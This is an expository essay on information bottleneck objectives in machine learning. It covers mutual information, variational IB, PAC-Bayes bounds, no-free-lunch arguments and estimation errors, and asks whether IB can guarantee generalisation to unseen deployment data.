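# Whether information bottleneck objectives can guarantee generalisation to unseen deployment data

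## The information bottleneck objective and three meanings of unseen data

The information bottleneck (IB) method summarises one variable while keeping the information needed to predict another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* as information theory, with speech, language and protein sequences among their examples. Machine-learning researchers later used it to train neural networks and proposed it as an explanation of why they work. The aim is for the network's internal representation to hold the information needed to predict its target and little else. Many papers argue that a network with such a representation should do well on unseen data. Whether this argument can support a guarantee depends on what "guarantee" and "unseen data" mean, and on a few quantities that need exact definitions first.

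### Bits, codes and sufficiency

X denotes a model's input, Y the target it must predict, and Z the representation, which is the internal code the model computes from X. The model's encoder maps X to Z, and its decoder maps Z to a prediction. In an image classifier, X might be the pixels, Y the name of the object, and Z the list of numbers in one hidden layer. An encoder may add noise, in which case it is a conditional distribution p(z|x) rather than a fixed function.

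Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a digit drawn evenly from ten has about 3.3, and a constant has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing the other. It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero exactly when the variables are independent. The conditional version, I(X;Z|Y), is the average number of bits you learn about X from Z when you already know Y. These quantities depend on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, so they can change when the distribution changes even if the network stays the same.

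Because the encoder computes Z from X alone, Z cannot contain more information about Y than X does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A representation that reaches this limit is called sufficient. Even a copy of the input is sufficient, so theorists also require minimality, which means that I(X;Z) is as small as it can be for a sufficient representation.

Both ideas come from older ones in statistics. A sufficient statistic of X for Y is a function of X that keeps all of X's information about Y, and it is minimal if you can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic groups the inputs as coarsely as possible without losing information about Y. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) explain in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. The bottleneck relaxes the problem by allowing a noisy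 encoder and some loss of information about Y.

### The objective and its one parameter

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek started from rate-distortion theory, the standard account of lossy compression. That theory needs a distortion function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is, and for something like speech nobody knows the right rule. Their way out was to let a second variable settle what matters. If Y is the transcript, the speaker's voice can go. If Y is the speaker's identity, the voice has to stay. The encoder then solves

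min I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β is an exchange rate: how many bits of description one bit about the target is worth. At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best encoder sends every input to a single point. As β grows, the best code becomes more detailed. Nothing happens before β passes 1, because Z never holds more bits about Y than it holds about X, so up to that value a constant code is always among the best.

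Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the optimal encoder:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Inputs that give the same conditional distribution of Y are therefore encoded the same way, and β controls how large a difference between these distributions the code ignores. The formula is implicit because p(y|z) itself depends on the encoder, so solving it requires an iterative algorithm.

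The information curve shows the best achievable trade-offs between I(X;Z), on the horizontal axis, and I(Z;Y), on the vertical axis. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) shades the region above the curve as inaccessible because no encoder can reach it, however long it is trained. The curve depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, not on the choice of network.

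In 1999, Tishby and colleagues assumed access to that joint distribution, p(x,y), and stated in a footnote that getting a good enough sample of it was outside the paper's scope. Their optimality result therefore applies to a known distribution and involves neither a training set nor unseen data. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite this as a reason to question how far the original optimality carries over to learning from samples.

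### A three-bit example

Let the input X be three independent fair bits, and let the target Y be the first of them. X has 3 bits of entropy, 1 of which is information about Y. Three possible codes for X compare as follows.

| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z\|Y) | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 − β |
| Z = first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − β |
| Z = constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

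The fourth column is the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), or what Z retains about the input X beyond what the target Y accounts for. It equals the difference between the other two quantities, I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

Copying the input and keeping only the first bit are both sufficient, but only the first-bit code is minimal. It is the best code when β is above 1, and the constant code is best when β is below 1. The full copy is never best, because at every β it keeps two more bits than the first-bit code and they add no information about Y. The constant code also has zero superfluous information, yet it is useless, so a low I(X;Z|Y) means little unless I(Z;Y) is reported with it. A code that kept only the second bit would have I(X;Z) = 1, the same as the first-bit code, but I(Z;Y) = 0, so the amount of compression does not show which bits were kept.

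The information curve here climbs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then runs flat. It has that shape, rising to H(Y) and then flat, whenever the target is a function of the input, as Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018). Many classification problems are of this kind, with one correct label per input. Turning β then does not trace out the curve. The solution jumps from keeping nothing to keeping everything relevant, and at β = 1 every point on the slope ties, including a silly code that passes on the label with some probability and otherwise outputs zero. (Kolchinsky and colleagues attach β to the compression term, so their β is the inverse of the one above.)

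### Making the objective trainable

Nobody can compute these mutual informations directly for images or text, only for variables that are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can evaluate. Most people who now talk about training with an IB objective mean this method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

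Their encoder network outputs a mean and a covariance for each input and draws z from the corresponding Gaussian. The true distribution of labels given a code, p(y|z), is out of reach, so a decoder q(y|z) stands in for it. No stand-in can beat the true distribution on average log-probability, which gives a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

H(Y) does not depend on the network and drops out of the optimisation. The overall distribution of codes, p(z), is equally hard to compute. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z) in its place, a standard Gaussian in their experiments, and this can only overstate the information:

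I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Together the bounds give a loss for each training example:

−log q(y|z) + γ KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier. The second penalises codes that carry a lot of information about their particular input. The weight γ corresponds to 1/β in the 1999 objective. Alemi and colleagues call this weight β, so a large β means strong compression in their paper but weak compression in the 1999 objective. Gradients do not pass through a random draw, but writing z as a function of the encoder's outputs and a separate noise variable makes ordinary gradient training possible.

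On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, VIB had a test error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable network without it and 1.17% for the best competing regulariser. VIB therefore made 25 fewer errors than the plain network on the 10,000 test images. Alemi and colleagues called it a decent regulariser. When γ exceeded about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code then held fewer than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits. The best results came at somewhat weaker compression, where the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits. That is much more than a minimal code would need, though the bound may overstate what the code held. Letting more information through raised I(Z;Y) on the training set but did not always raise it on the test set.

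### Why compression was expected to help

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on fresh data from the training distribution minus the average loss on the training set. A model can have a small gap and a large error. In the three-bit example, a model with a constant code is wrong about half the time on both the training set and fresh data, so its gap is close to zero.

One reason to expect compression to narrow the gap concerns nuisances, variables that affect the input and carry no information about the target, such as the lighting in a photograph. For a sufficient representation and a nuisance N that reaches Z only through X, Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that

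I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

When I(X;Z) is at its minimum, the code carries no information about nuisances. In the example, the second and third bits are nuisances, and the limit on information about them is 2 bits for the full copy and 0 for the first-bit code. A decoder that receives no information about a nuisance cannot use an accidental correlation between it and the labels. However, the inequality holds under one joint distribution, and a variable that is a nuisance under that distribution may not be one under another.

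The more influential argument came from Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They borrowed finite-sample bounds that Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had proved in 2010. Suppose the code can take K different values, there are |Y| labels, and the training set has n examples. Then the true information about the target and its estimate Î from the sample satisfy

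I(Z;Y) ≤ Î(Z;Y) + O(K|Y|/√n)

with a similar statement for I(X;Z), whose error term is O(K/√n). The number of possible inputs does not appear. What counts is the number of codes, and Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K by an effective number, roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z). On that reading each extra bit in the code doubles the error term, and undoing the damage takes four times as much data. The full copy in the three-bit example has 8 codes against 2 for the first-bit code, so it needs sixteen times as many examples for the same assurance. For a raw image the figure is hopeless. They concluded that the input layer alone cannot guarantee good generalisation, that hidden layers must compress, and that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

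"Necessary" is too strong, because the argument shows only that compression is needed to make this particular upper bound small, and a network can have a small error even when the bound is large. Bounds based on counting parameters have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that they become vacuous, so high that they would hold for any model, once the parameters far outnumber the examples, yet many such networks generalise well. Replacing K with 2 to the power I(X;Z) is also an approximation added to the theorem. The classical criterion assumes that the encoder is fixed in advance, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption can fail when the encoder is learned from the data.

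*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still links the "minimal-sufficient" principle to generalisation through a memorising phase followed by a compressing phase, although researchers dispute whether networks go through such phases at all. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) is more cautious, stating that compression patterns alone do not provide a general explanation.

### Three things "unseen" can mean

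Papers on the bottleneck often speak of unseen data as if it were one thing. It covers at least three situations.

The mildest meaning of unseen data is a new example from the distribution that produced the training set. The generalisation gap refers only to this case. Even here a model can fail badly. Zhao gives the example of addition modulo 5 with three training sums, 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table gets all three right but has no answer for 2+4, while a model that has learned the rule outputs 1. The lookup table fails because 2+4 was missing from the training set, even though the distribution hasn't shifted.

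In other cases the task stays the same and the distribution changes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, from semantic shift, where the relation between input and target changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the label "out-of-distribution" does not by itself specify what changed.

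Covariate shift alone can make a code that is perfect in training fail in deployment. Suppose Y is the first bit in both settings, but in training the second bit always equals the first. A code that keeps only the second bit then has I(X;Z) = 1, I(Z;Y) = 1 and no superfluous information, so it ties with the first-bit code at every β. If the bits are independent again in deployment, the second-bit code carries no information about Y and its predictions are right half the time.

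The third situation is a different task. The first-bit code is now used to predict the second bit, with all three bits independent as before. The code contains 0 bits of information about the second bit, because the encoder discarded that bit as superfluous to the original task. The full copy, which the objective ranked below the first-bit code at every β, would have retained it. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this as out-of-distribution generalisation at the level of tasks instead of samples. Its models train on tasks from one part of a task space and are tested on tasks from outside it. All of those tasks are linear relationships, so the old and new tasks have something in common, unlike the two independent bits here.

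### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee in learning theory has three parts: a stated bound on some quantity, a probability with which the bound holds, and the assumptions behind it. Zhao gives a simple one. Take a finite list of candidate rules H, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and suppose one of them is always correct. Draw N examples independently from a distribution and pick a rule that makes no mistakes on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on fresh draws from that distribution is at most

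(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / N

For three-bit inputs there are 256 possible yes-or-no rules. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error is 8.5%, whether or not the bits are fair. With 8 examples the formula gives 107%, which is vacuous. If the encoder passes on only the first bit, 4 rules remain and the limit at 100 examples falls to 4.4%. So compression can tighten the guarantee, provided the encoder is fixed before the data are seen. If the learner chooses which single bit to keep after seeing the data, it has 8 rules to pick from and the limit is 5.1%.

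Bounds for neural networks have the same parts but use more complicated mathematics. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) uses a theorem from the PAC-Bayes literature (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") that bounds the test loss in terms of the training loss and a measure of information in the weights. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for independent examples from one distribution and a loss with a known maximum. Some other bounds hold only on average over all the training sets that could have been drawn. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, a PAC-Bayes bound is more specific, since it holds with a given probability for the training set actually observed, and a "single-draw" version covers the particular model that training returned. The single-draw version is therefore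 the most relevant to someone deploying one model.

A tendency is weaker than a guarantee. VIB's lower error on MNIST is a tendency, as is the correlation between last-layer compression and accuracy that Chelombiev and colleagues found in 2019. Such results can be good reasons to try a method, but they give no numerical bound on the next model's error. A counterexample, such as the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues that generalised without compressing, would refute a theorem but doesn't rule out a tendency.

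A guarantee can also be valid without covering deployment. In the earlier training distribution, the second bit always equals the first. The rule "copy the second bit" is one of the 8 single-bit rules and makes no mistakes on 100 examples, so the theorem limits its error on fresh draws from that distribution to 5.1%, and its true error on them is zero. But if the second bit matches the first only half the time in deployment, the rule is wrong half the time.

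## Saying which data the objective is computed on

Tishby and colleagues assumed a known joint distribution, but people who train a network have only a finite list of examples. They want the representation to be sufficient and free of nuisance information on inputs the network will receive later, none of which are in the list. The central objection to bottleneck-based claims about deployment is that training computes the objective on past data, while the claims are about future data.

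### Weights and activations

Achille and colleagues state the objection in terms of weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they are all that remains of the training set, so they represent past data. The activations are the outputs of the network's layers for one input, so at deployment they represent future data. The representation Z in the bottleneck objective is a set of activations.

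Nobody needs predictions for the training examples, whose labels are already known. What people want is activations that keep everything relevant to future targets and ignore nuisances in future inputs. Achille and colleagues separate four things that papers on the bottleneck often run together:

| Property | Data | What a developer can do during training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the weights | Past | Measure it, as the training loss |
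| Minimality of the weights | Past | Measure the information in the weights, under a chosen code |
| Sufficiency of the activations | Future | Bound the test loss without being able to compute it |
| Minimality and invariance of the activations | Future | Try to derive them from properties of the weights |

A bottleneck penalty such as VIB's is aimed at the last row, but its value during training comes from past inputs.

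### The bottleneck on a training set

To see how much this matters, take three independent fair bits again, with the first bit as the target, and suppose the training set consists of 000, 011, 101 and 110. One encoder keeps the first bit. Another outputs 1 if the second and third bits differ and 0 if they match. The two encoders produce identical codes on these four inputs. On the other four (001, 010, 100 and 111), the second encoder's code is always the opposite of the target.

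On the training set, both codes have I(X;Z) = 1, I(Z;Y) = 1 and no superfluous information, so the objective has the same value for both at every β. Over all eight inputs, the second code has I(Z;Y) = 0. A decoder trained on this code with the training set would be wrong on every unseen input. This happens without distribution shift, since all eight inputs are equally likely throughout.

Achille and colleagues call the bottleneck on activations "degenerate" when computed on the training set, and conclude that it cannot enforce any desirable property at training time. One reason is that most trained networks are deterministic, which makes I(X;Z) infinite or constant whatever the network has learned, as *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) also notes. A noisy encoder like VIB's avoids this problem but not the one in the example. If no input occurs twice in a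 training set, the label is a function of the input within that set, even if the real labels are noisy or random. This allows the trivial solutions that Kolchinsky and colleagues found. A code that just lists each example's label is both sufficient and minimal on the training set, and a network that had memorised random labels could reach the same score.

A real network can't implement every possible code, and its architecture and training may well favour the first-bit encoder over the other one. The objective doesn't contribute to that preference, because its value is the same for both encoders.

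Developers compute both bottleneck objectives and the ordinary cross-entropy loss on past data. For ordinary training, theorems connect training loss to test loss under stated conditions. A bottleneck penalty needs such a theorem before its value on the training set counts as evidence about new inputs.

### Objectives that include future samples

Separate symbols for past and future samples make the gap between them visible. *General Information Bottleneck Objectives and their Applications to Machine Learning* (Mukherjee, 2019) adopts these symbols from *Variational Predictive Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, 2019). The training set is x_P = {x₁, …, x_N}, with P for past, and the samples that arrive later are x_F = {x_N+1, …}, with F for future. With labelled data, each sample is an input and its target. Both sets come from the same data-generating process, φ.

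If X_P and Y_P are the inputs and targets in the training set, the bottleneck objective becomes

min I(Z;X_P) − β I(Z;Y_P)

As Mukherjee remarks, x_F does not appear in the information bottleneck objective, because its inventors designed it to summarise given data, not to train models.

Alemi wrote down what a learner would actually want. If w stands for the weights, the aim is to

maximise I(w;x_F) while holding I(w;x_P) at a fixed value

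Alemi conceded that this "seems wholly out of reach", and then found a way to make progress. Training computes the weights from x_P alone, which gives the identity

I(w;x_F) = I(w;x_P) − I(w;x_P|x_F)

The last term is what the weights retain about the training set beyond anything that future samples could reveal, in other words the accidents of the particular sample. An exact calculation needs p(w|x_F), the distribution of the weights given only the future samples. Alemi substitutes a fixed distribution q(w) that does not depend on x_F. This can only overstate the term, so it gives a valid upper bound. A similar bound on I(w;x_P) leads to an objective that a developer can compute from the training set:

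min E[log(p(w|x_P)/q(w)) − β Σ log q(xᵢ|w)]

With β = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and as β grows it approaches maximum likelihood, which just fits the training data.

The best q(w) is the average distribution of the weights, which makes the bound on the last term of the identity equal to I(w;x_P). The bound therefore overstates that term by exactly I(w;x_F), the quantity the learner was meant to maximise. So the computable objective may be a sensible training rule, but its value does not show how much information the weights contain about future data.

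If the process φ that generates both past and future data were fixed and known, past and future draws would be independent, and I(w;x_F) would be zero for every training method. It is positive only because φ is uncertain and past draws help to identify it. Alemi notes that with unlimited future draws, I(w;x_F) becomes the information the weights hold about φ. If deployment data come from some other process, knowing φ may not help.

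### Information in the weights

Achille and Soatto answered the objection by moving the bottleneck from the activations to the weights, where the data are all in the past. They split the expected training loss into four terms, one of which is negative. The negative term is the information that the weights hold about the training labels over and above information about the distribution that produced them. A network can lower its loss by increasing this term, and that is what memorising labels amounts to. To prevent it, they add a penalty:

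training loss + β I(w;x_P)

A large β here means strong compression. The argument for the penalty is that learning the distribution takes a limited amount of information, however many examples there are, while memorising the examples takes an amount proportional to their number.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Storing one of ten labels takes ln 10 = 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Memorising a label reduces the loss by 2.30 nats but adds a penalty of β times 2.30 nats, so the theory predicts memorisation only when β is below 1. Networks of several architectures, trained on 10,000 of these images, switched sharply from memorising the labels to not fitting them at a value of β close to 1. With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Making the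 labels fully random raised the measured information by about 3 nats per example, fairly close to 2.30. This is good evidence that the measured information tracks memorisation, but it sets no limit on test error.

Nobody can compute I(w;x_P) from one training set, because it is an average over all the training sets that might have occurred. Achille and colleagues therefore work with KL(Q‖P). P is a distribution over weights that someone chooses before seeing the data, and Q is one chosen afterwards. The information in the weights is the value of KL(Q‖P) for the Q that minimises

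average training loss under Q + β KL(Q‖P)

They avoid the Bayesian words "prior" and "posterior" because neither distribution has to describe anyone's beliefs or any randomness in training. The trained weights are fixed numbers, and Q describes how much they can change before the loss gets worse. A weight that can change a lot without making the loss worse needs few digits to store.

For a single weight the sum is short. Let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, suppose the trained weight is 1, and let Q be a normal distribution around 1 with standard deviation s. Then

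KL(Q‖P) = s²/2 − ln s

This is 0.5 nats for s = 1, 2.3 for s = 0.1 and 4.6 for s = 0.01, so each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3 nats.

The two definitions agree only when P is the average of Q over all possible training sets. The expected KL then equals I(w;x_P), and any other P makes it larger. Finding this average requires knowing the data distribution, so in practice people use a cruder P.

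### The PAC-Bayes bound in numbers

The link to future data is a theorem from McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, the N training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and someone fixes P and a number β > 1/2 before the draw. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

L_test(Q) ≤ [1 / (1 − 1/(2β))] × [L_train(Q) + (β/N)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))]

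L_train(Q) is the mean loss per training example, and L_test(Q) is the expected loss on a new draw, both averaged over weights drawn from Q. P must be independent of the training sample. Otherwise, P could be set equal to Q after training, which would make the KL term zero, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states a related bound with the same requirement.

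Readers who use the formula from Achille and colleagues should divide the training loss by N, because the paper defines that loss as a sum over examples and puts the same symbol into the bound without dividing. As written, the formula would give a bound of about 5,000 for 50,000 examples with a mean loss of 0.05, whose losses sum to 2,500. McAllester's theorem uses the mean, and the earlier paper by Achille and Soatto correctly divides the summed loss by N. The error is only in the notation. When the bound uses the mean, minimising the summed loss plus β KL(Q‖P) is the same as minimising the bound.

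The loss must also have a maximum, and cross-entropy has none, so McAllester caps it at a chosen value. The following calculation uses the error rate instead, which is simpler because it already lies between 0 and 1.

Let β = 1, N = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and the mean training loss be 0.05. The factor in front is then 2, and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With a KL of 1,000 nats,

2 × (0.05 + 1,003/50,000) ≈ 0.14

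so the network gets at most about 14% of new examples wrong. With 25,000 nats,

2 × (0.05 + 25,003/50,000) ≈ 1.1

which is vacuous. The bound passes 1 at about 22,500 nats, or 4 kilobytes. A network with a million weights at 2.3 nats each holds a hundred times that. To stay under the limit, its weights would have to average about 0.02 nats.

Whether a bound is vacuous depends partly on which theorem one uses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a tighter one, in which the free parameter can be optimised after seeing the data. The same inputs give these limits on the error rate:

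| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Bound with β = 1 | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 25,000 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 115,000 | 4.70 | 0.93 |

The last row is roughly the amount of information needed to store 50,000 labels from ten classes. The tighter bound stays below 1 even there, but random guessing among ten equally common classes has an error rate of 0.90, so the error rate of guessing is a better standard for a useful bound than 1.

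The choice of P can matter more than the choice of theorem. Achille and colleagues trained a one-dimensional toy model on 100 data points and measured the information using two choices of P. The best Gaussian P gave 4,000 to 5,000 nats, and the ideal P, averaged over training sets, gave about 4. With 100 examples and β = 1, the information term would add at least 80 to the bound for the Gaussian P and 0.14 for the ideal P. They could find the ideal P only because they had written the program that generated the data.

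For realistic networks, they acknowledge that the description length of millions of weights easily exceeds that of the labels. In the earlier paper, P also does not integrate to 1, so the KL is defined only up to an arbitrary constant, and Achille and Soatto say this makes the error bound vacuous under their model. These papers therefore justify penalising the information in the weights, but that does not certify a network.

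Certificates for large models usually depend on severe compression. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of such models are often vacuous. One remedy is to encode only the change from an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for language models trained further on problems with checkable answers, but a tight bound still requires compressing the change into very few parameters.

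Even a small bound applies only to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q. A developer who deploys the trained weights without the noise needs a further argument to extend the bound to them.

### From the weights to the activations

The PAC-Bayes bound addresses the sufficiency of the activations, the third row of the table of properties. Achille and Soatto derived a link from the information in the weights to the information in the activations to address minimality and invariance, the fourth row.

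In their first version, training adds multiplicative noise to the weights. For a single linear layer, and under assumptions that include uncorrelated input components, less information in the weights means less information in the activations, with the statistical dependence between the components of Z counted in. For several layers they have only an upper limit:

I(X;Z) ≤ min over layers k of d_k (g_k + 1)

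where d_k is the number of units in layer k, and g_k is a positive number that shrinks as the noise in that layer's weights grows. However strong the noise, the limit never falls below one nat per unit in the narrowest layer. If that layer has 192 units, the limit is at least 192 nats, while naming one of ten classes takes 2.3. The theorem therefore cannot certify that a deep network's code is close to minimal.

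The second version, by Achille and colleagues, doesn't need noise during training. They imagine adding as much noise to the trained weights as the network can tolerate, and define the effective information in the activations as the information about X that remains in Z with that noise added. The tolerable noise depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output distribution changes when the weights move slightly. They show that when the Fisher information in the weights falls, so does the effective information between inputs and activations. They combine this with the earlier result that minimal sufficient codes are the most invariant, and conclude that a network with minimal information in its weights must learn an effectively invariant representation of future inputs.

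That conclusion depends heavily on the word "effectively". Achille and colleagues note that people can reconstruct the original image from the last layer of a network trained only to classify. The nuisance information is still in the activations, but the trained classifier doesn't use it, so a new decoder attached to the same layer may recover it. The derivation also relies on small-noise approximations and assumes that each code points to a narrow range of inputs. It shows the direction in which one quantity changes with another, but doesn't give a bound that holds with a stated probability. The link between the Fisher information and the mutual information in the generalisation bound relies on a further approximation about how the usual training algorithm behaves.

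The link also holds in only one direction, in that little information in the weights implies little effective information in the activations. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* cites the 2018 version of the link in its argument that a bottleneck model has a better generalisation bound than an ordinary one, but the link alone does not imply that penalising the activations reduces KL(Q‖P).

Achille and Soatto found some experimental support for this. They added ten small squares at random positions to each MNIST digit, as a nuisance N, and trained classifiers with different limits on the information in the weights. Tighter limits lowered the estimate of I(Z;N), the information the representation Z carries about the nuisance, while I(Z;Y), its information about the label, stayed about constant. They estimated I(Z;N) by training a second network to detect the nuisance, a method with no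 guaranteed accuracy, and all the squares came from one generator.

### Why some assumption about the future is unavoidable

The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that future examples are independent draws from the distribution that produced the training set. Achille and Soatto remark that their link from weights to activations has no such explicit assumption and relies on sufficiency instead, which they say may be unachievable if the test distribution is entirely different. But the sufficiency in question is sufficiency on future data. In their theory the evidence for it is the PAC-Bayes bound, and so the assumption comes back. (For tasks that nobody foresaw, Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue for maximising the information a model shares with its training data.)

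The no-free-lunch theorems explain why the assumption can't be dropped. In the example with four training inputs, the other four inputs can have 16 different sets of labels. Any fixed rule gets all four right under one set and none right under another, and its average over the 16 is two out of four, the same as guessing. The training set is identical in all 16 cases, so the training loss, KL(Q‖P) and the bottleneck objective are identical too and can't be used to tell which case is real. If deployment consisted only of those four inputs, nothing computed on the training set would limit the error.

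Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, count the cases in the same way for eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, defined by three yes-or-no features, of which six have been tasted and two have not. They reject the popular conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good, because it gives every labelling the same probability, which amounts to assuming a world where learning is impossible. They defend the weaker claim that any method that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method is therefore biased towards some situations, and the data alone cannot justify that bias.

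In the PAC-Bayes bound this bias is the prior P, which determines whether the bound is small. The bound holds whenever the data are drawn independently from one distribution, whatever the labels are like. It therefore still holds for random labels, but fitting them takes about 2.3 nats per label and the result is no better than guessing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the no-free-lunch theorem under independent sampling from an unknown distribution, so the sampling assumption alone favours no classifier over another when averaged over all distributions.

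There is reasonable empirical support for a P that favours models with short descriptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and that such a P gives useful bounds, even for image networks applied to tabular data with no spatial structure. These bounds still assume that test examples come from the training distribution, and compressibility is not evidence that they do. To check this assumption, a developer needs samples from deployment or knowledge of how the deployment data will arise.

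## Estimating sufficiency and minimality from a finite sample

Researchers must estimate I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) from samples before they can apply any bound that depends on them. Even when the samples come from the right distribution, these estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers who measured I(X;Z) in nearly identical small networks disagreed for years about whether it falls during training. The true value in such networks is often infinite or constant, and each estimation method replaces it with a different finite number.

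### What each estimator computes

The plug-in estimator counts how often each pair of values occurs in the sample and puts these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. On the previous section's four training examples, it estimates I(Z;Y) as 1 bit for the code that compares the second and third bits, although the true value is 0. The estimate is usually too high because chance patterns in the counts are treated as dependence. With 1,000 equally common codes, ten labels and 10,000 examples, the estimate of I(Z;Y) averages more than half a bit even if codes and labels are independent. If no two examples share a code, the estimate equals the entropy of the labels in the sample, whatever those labels are.

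*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for a sample size that suffices for a given precision. This size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the table of x and y values. For the sample frequencies to differ from the true ones by at most 0.1 in total, with 95% confidence, about 1,100 examples are enough for a 2-by-2 table, and about 1.4 million are enough for a table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns.

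Hidden layers contain real numbers, which almost never repeat, so counting how often each value occurs requires rounding first. The main estimators differ in how they handle this problem.

| Estimator | What it computes | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in counts | Mutual information of the frequencies in the sample | Usually too high for I(Z;Y), but never above log N for N examples |
| Binning | The plug-in value after rounding each activation to an interval | Rounding lowers the value, and wider bins lower it more |
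| Kernel density | The information that would remain if each activation had Gaussian noise of a chosen width | Depends on the width: narrower noise gives a higher value |
| Noise inside the network | The information in a network that really runs with that noise | Either way, within a proved margin |
| Variational bounds | For I(X;Z), the average KL from a fixed distribution; for I(Z;Y), the decoder's average log-probability plus H(Y) | Too high for I(X;Z), too low for I(Z;Y) |

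The variational bounds err in a useful direction, because subtracting the lower bound on I(Z;Y) from the upper bound on I(X;Z) can only overstate the superfluous information, apart from sampling error. The ordinary cross-entropy loss gives the same kind of lower bound on I(Z;Y), as Kolchinsky and colleagues note, but during training this bound applies to the empirical distribution of the training set. The variational bounds can also be loose, so the VIB results on MNIST leave open how close the code was to minimal.

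### Infinite and constant mutual information

Most trained networks add no noise. If the input is continuous and every layer applies a strictly increasing function such as tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite, because arbitrarily fine differences between activations can carry information about X. If the input comes from a finite list, distinct inputs get different activations for all but a negligible set of weights, so Z identifies the input exactly and I(X;Z) = H(X) before, during and after training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) concludes that any rise or fall in I(X;Z) in earlier plots for such networks must come from estimation error.

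A single neuron is enough to reproduce the effect. Let the input be −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let the neuron output tanh(wx). The four outputs differ for every weight w above zero, so the true I(X;Z) is always 2 bits. A ReLU neuron outputs wx when that is positive and 0 otherwise. It merges the two negative inputs, so its true value is always 1.5 bits. With binning, the values in bits become:

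| Weight w | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, 2,000 bins | ReLU, bins as wide as the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

With 30 bins, the tanh neuron seems to gain a bit of information and then lose it as its weight grows. At w = 3, its outputs for the inputs 1 and 3 are 0.995 and 1.000, which fall into the same bin, although a decoder could still tell them apart. The ReLU neuron's binned information doesn't fall this way because its outputs keep spreading out. Weights usually grow during training, so a plot of binned information against training time can show a compression phase even though the neuron has lost no information.

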